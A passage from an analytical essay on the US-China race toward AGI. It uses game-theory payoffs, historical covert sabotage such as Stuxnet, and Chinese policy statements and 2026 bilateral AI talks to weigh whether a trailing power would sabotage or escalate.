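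*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race to AGI and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen. Two states each get 50 if neither sabotages the other. A state that sabotages its rival loses 5 and gains 15, while the rival loses 20. If only one state sabotages, it gets 60 and its rival gets 30. If both do, each gets 40. Whatever its rival does, each state gets 10 more by sabotaging, so both end up with 40 instead of 50.

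Root also extends the model to dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other actors, which could give the players reason to cooperate. Suppose that each act of sabotage in the simple game also lowers both states' payoffs by 15, perhaps because it leads them to skip safety tests. A state that sabotages alone now gets 45, less than the 50 it gets if both hold back. If its rival sabotages, it gets 15 by holding back and 10 by sabotaging too, so neither state has any reason to sabotage the other.

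Earlier cases suggest that covert sabotage does not usually lead to war. In the early 1980s the CIA let faulty technology reach Soviet agents who were trying to steal American designs, according to Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped to plan the operation. The malware Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Neither operation started a war, but they are fairly weak evidence. Soviet officials may not have realised that the technology had been sabotaged, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. In both cases the stronger side sabotaged the weaker one.

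AI could therefore differ from the three historical cases without causing an open war. A trailing power might race, bargain and secretly sabotage its rival's projects at the same time. The danger is that the sabotage fails to remove the threat but is visible enough to provoke a response. The trailing state would then have to choose between giving up and escalating.

### How China has behaved so far

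China's leaders have wanted to lead in AI since at least 2017, when a government plan set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is less clear that they expect superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about putting AI to use, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

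Some Chinese businesses are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says his company is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. But Delaney finds that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could take Beijing by surprise.

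Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, and that the technology may also cause systemic risks. It says AI could spread instability across borders through cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and disinformation, and it wants AI safety to be an important topic in high-level talks with the United States. These shared dangers give China a reason to talk, but it could also have a reason to attack if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. The institute's views are not official policy, and a text that supports dialogue is unlikely to contain threats.

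Beijing's visible responses to the American lead in 2026, such as its support for Huawei and its bargaining over minerals, were peaceful. Most were aimed at the export controls, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese officials judged the American models released that year.

The two governments also agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

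An incident channel could help in a crisis over sabotage. If a Chinese data centre failed, American officials could use the channel to deny responsibility before China retaliated, although China might not believe them. But a channel does not limit either country's AI or let either country inspect the other's, so it does not ease the commitment problem.

China's conduct is fairly good evidence that its leaders would rather catch up than fight when they are only months behind, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they were further behind. In the table above, the same government responds peacefully to a loss of 50 but attacks when the loss is 200, and an observer who had seen only its response to the smaller loss could not have predicted the attack.

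The public record may also be incomplete, because a government that sabotages an AI company will try to hide it, and the company may not notice or may prefer to say nothing. If Beijing began to expect an American breakthrough, its other responses would be easier to see. It might publicly warn that it would not tolerate a particular kind of AI project, hurry to protect its nuclear command systems, or offer to limit its own AI in exchange for American limits and inspections.
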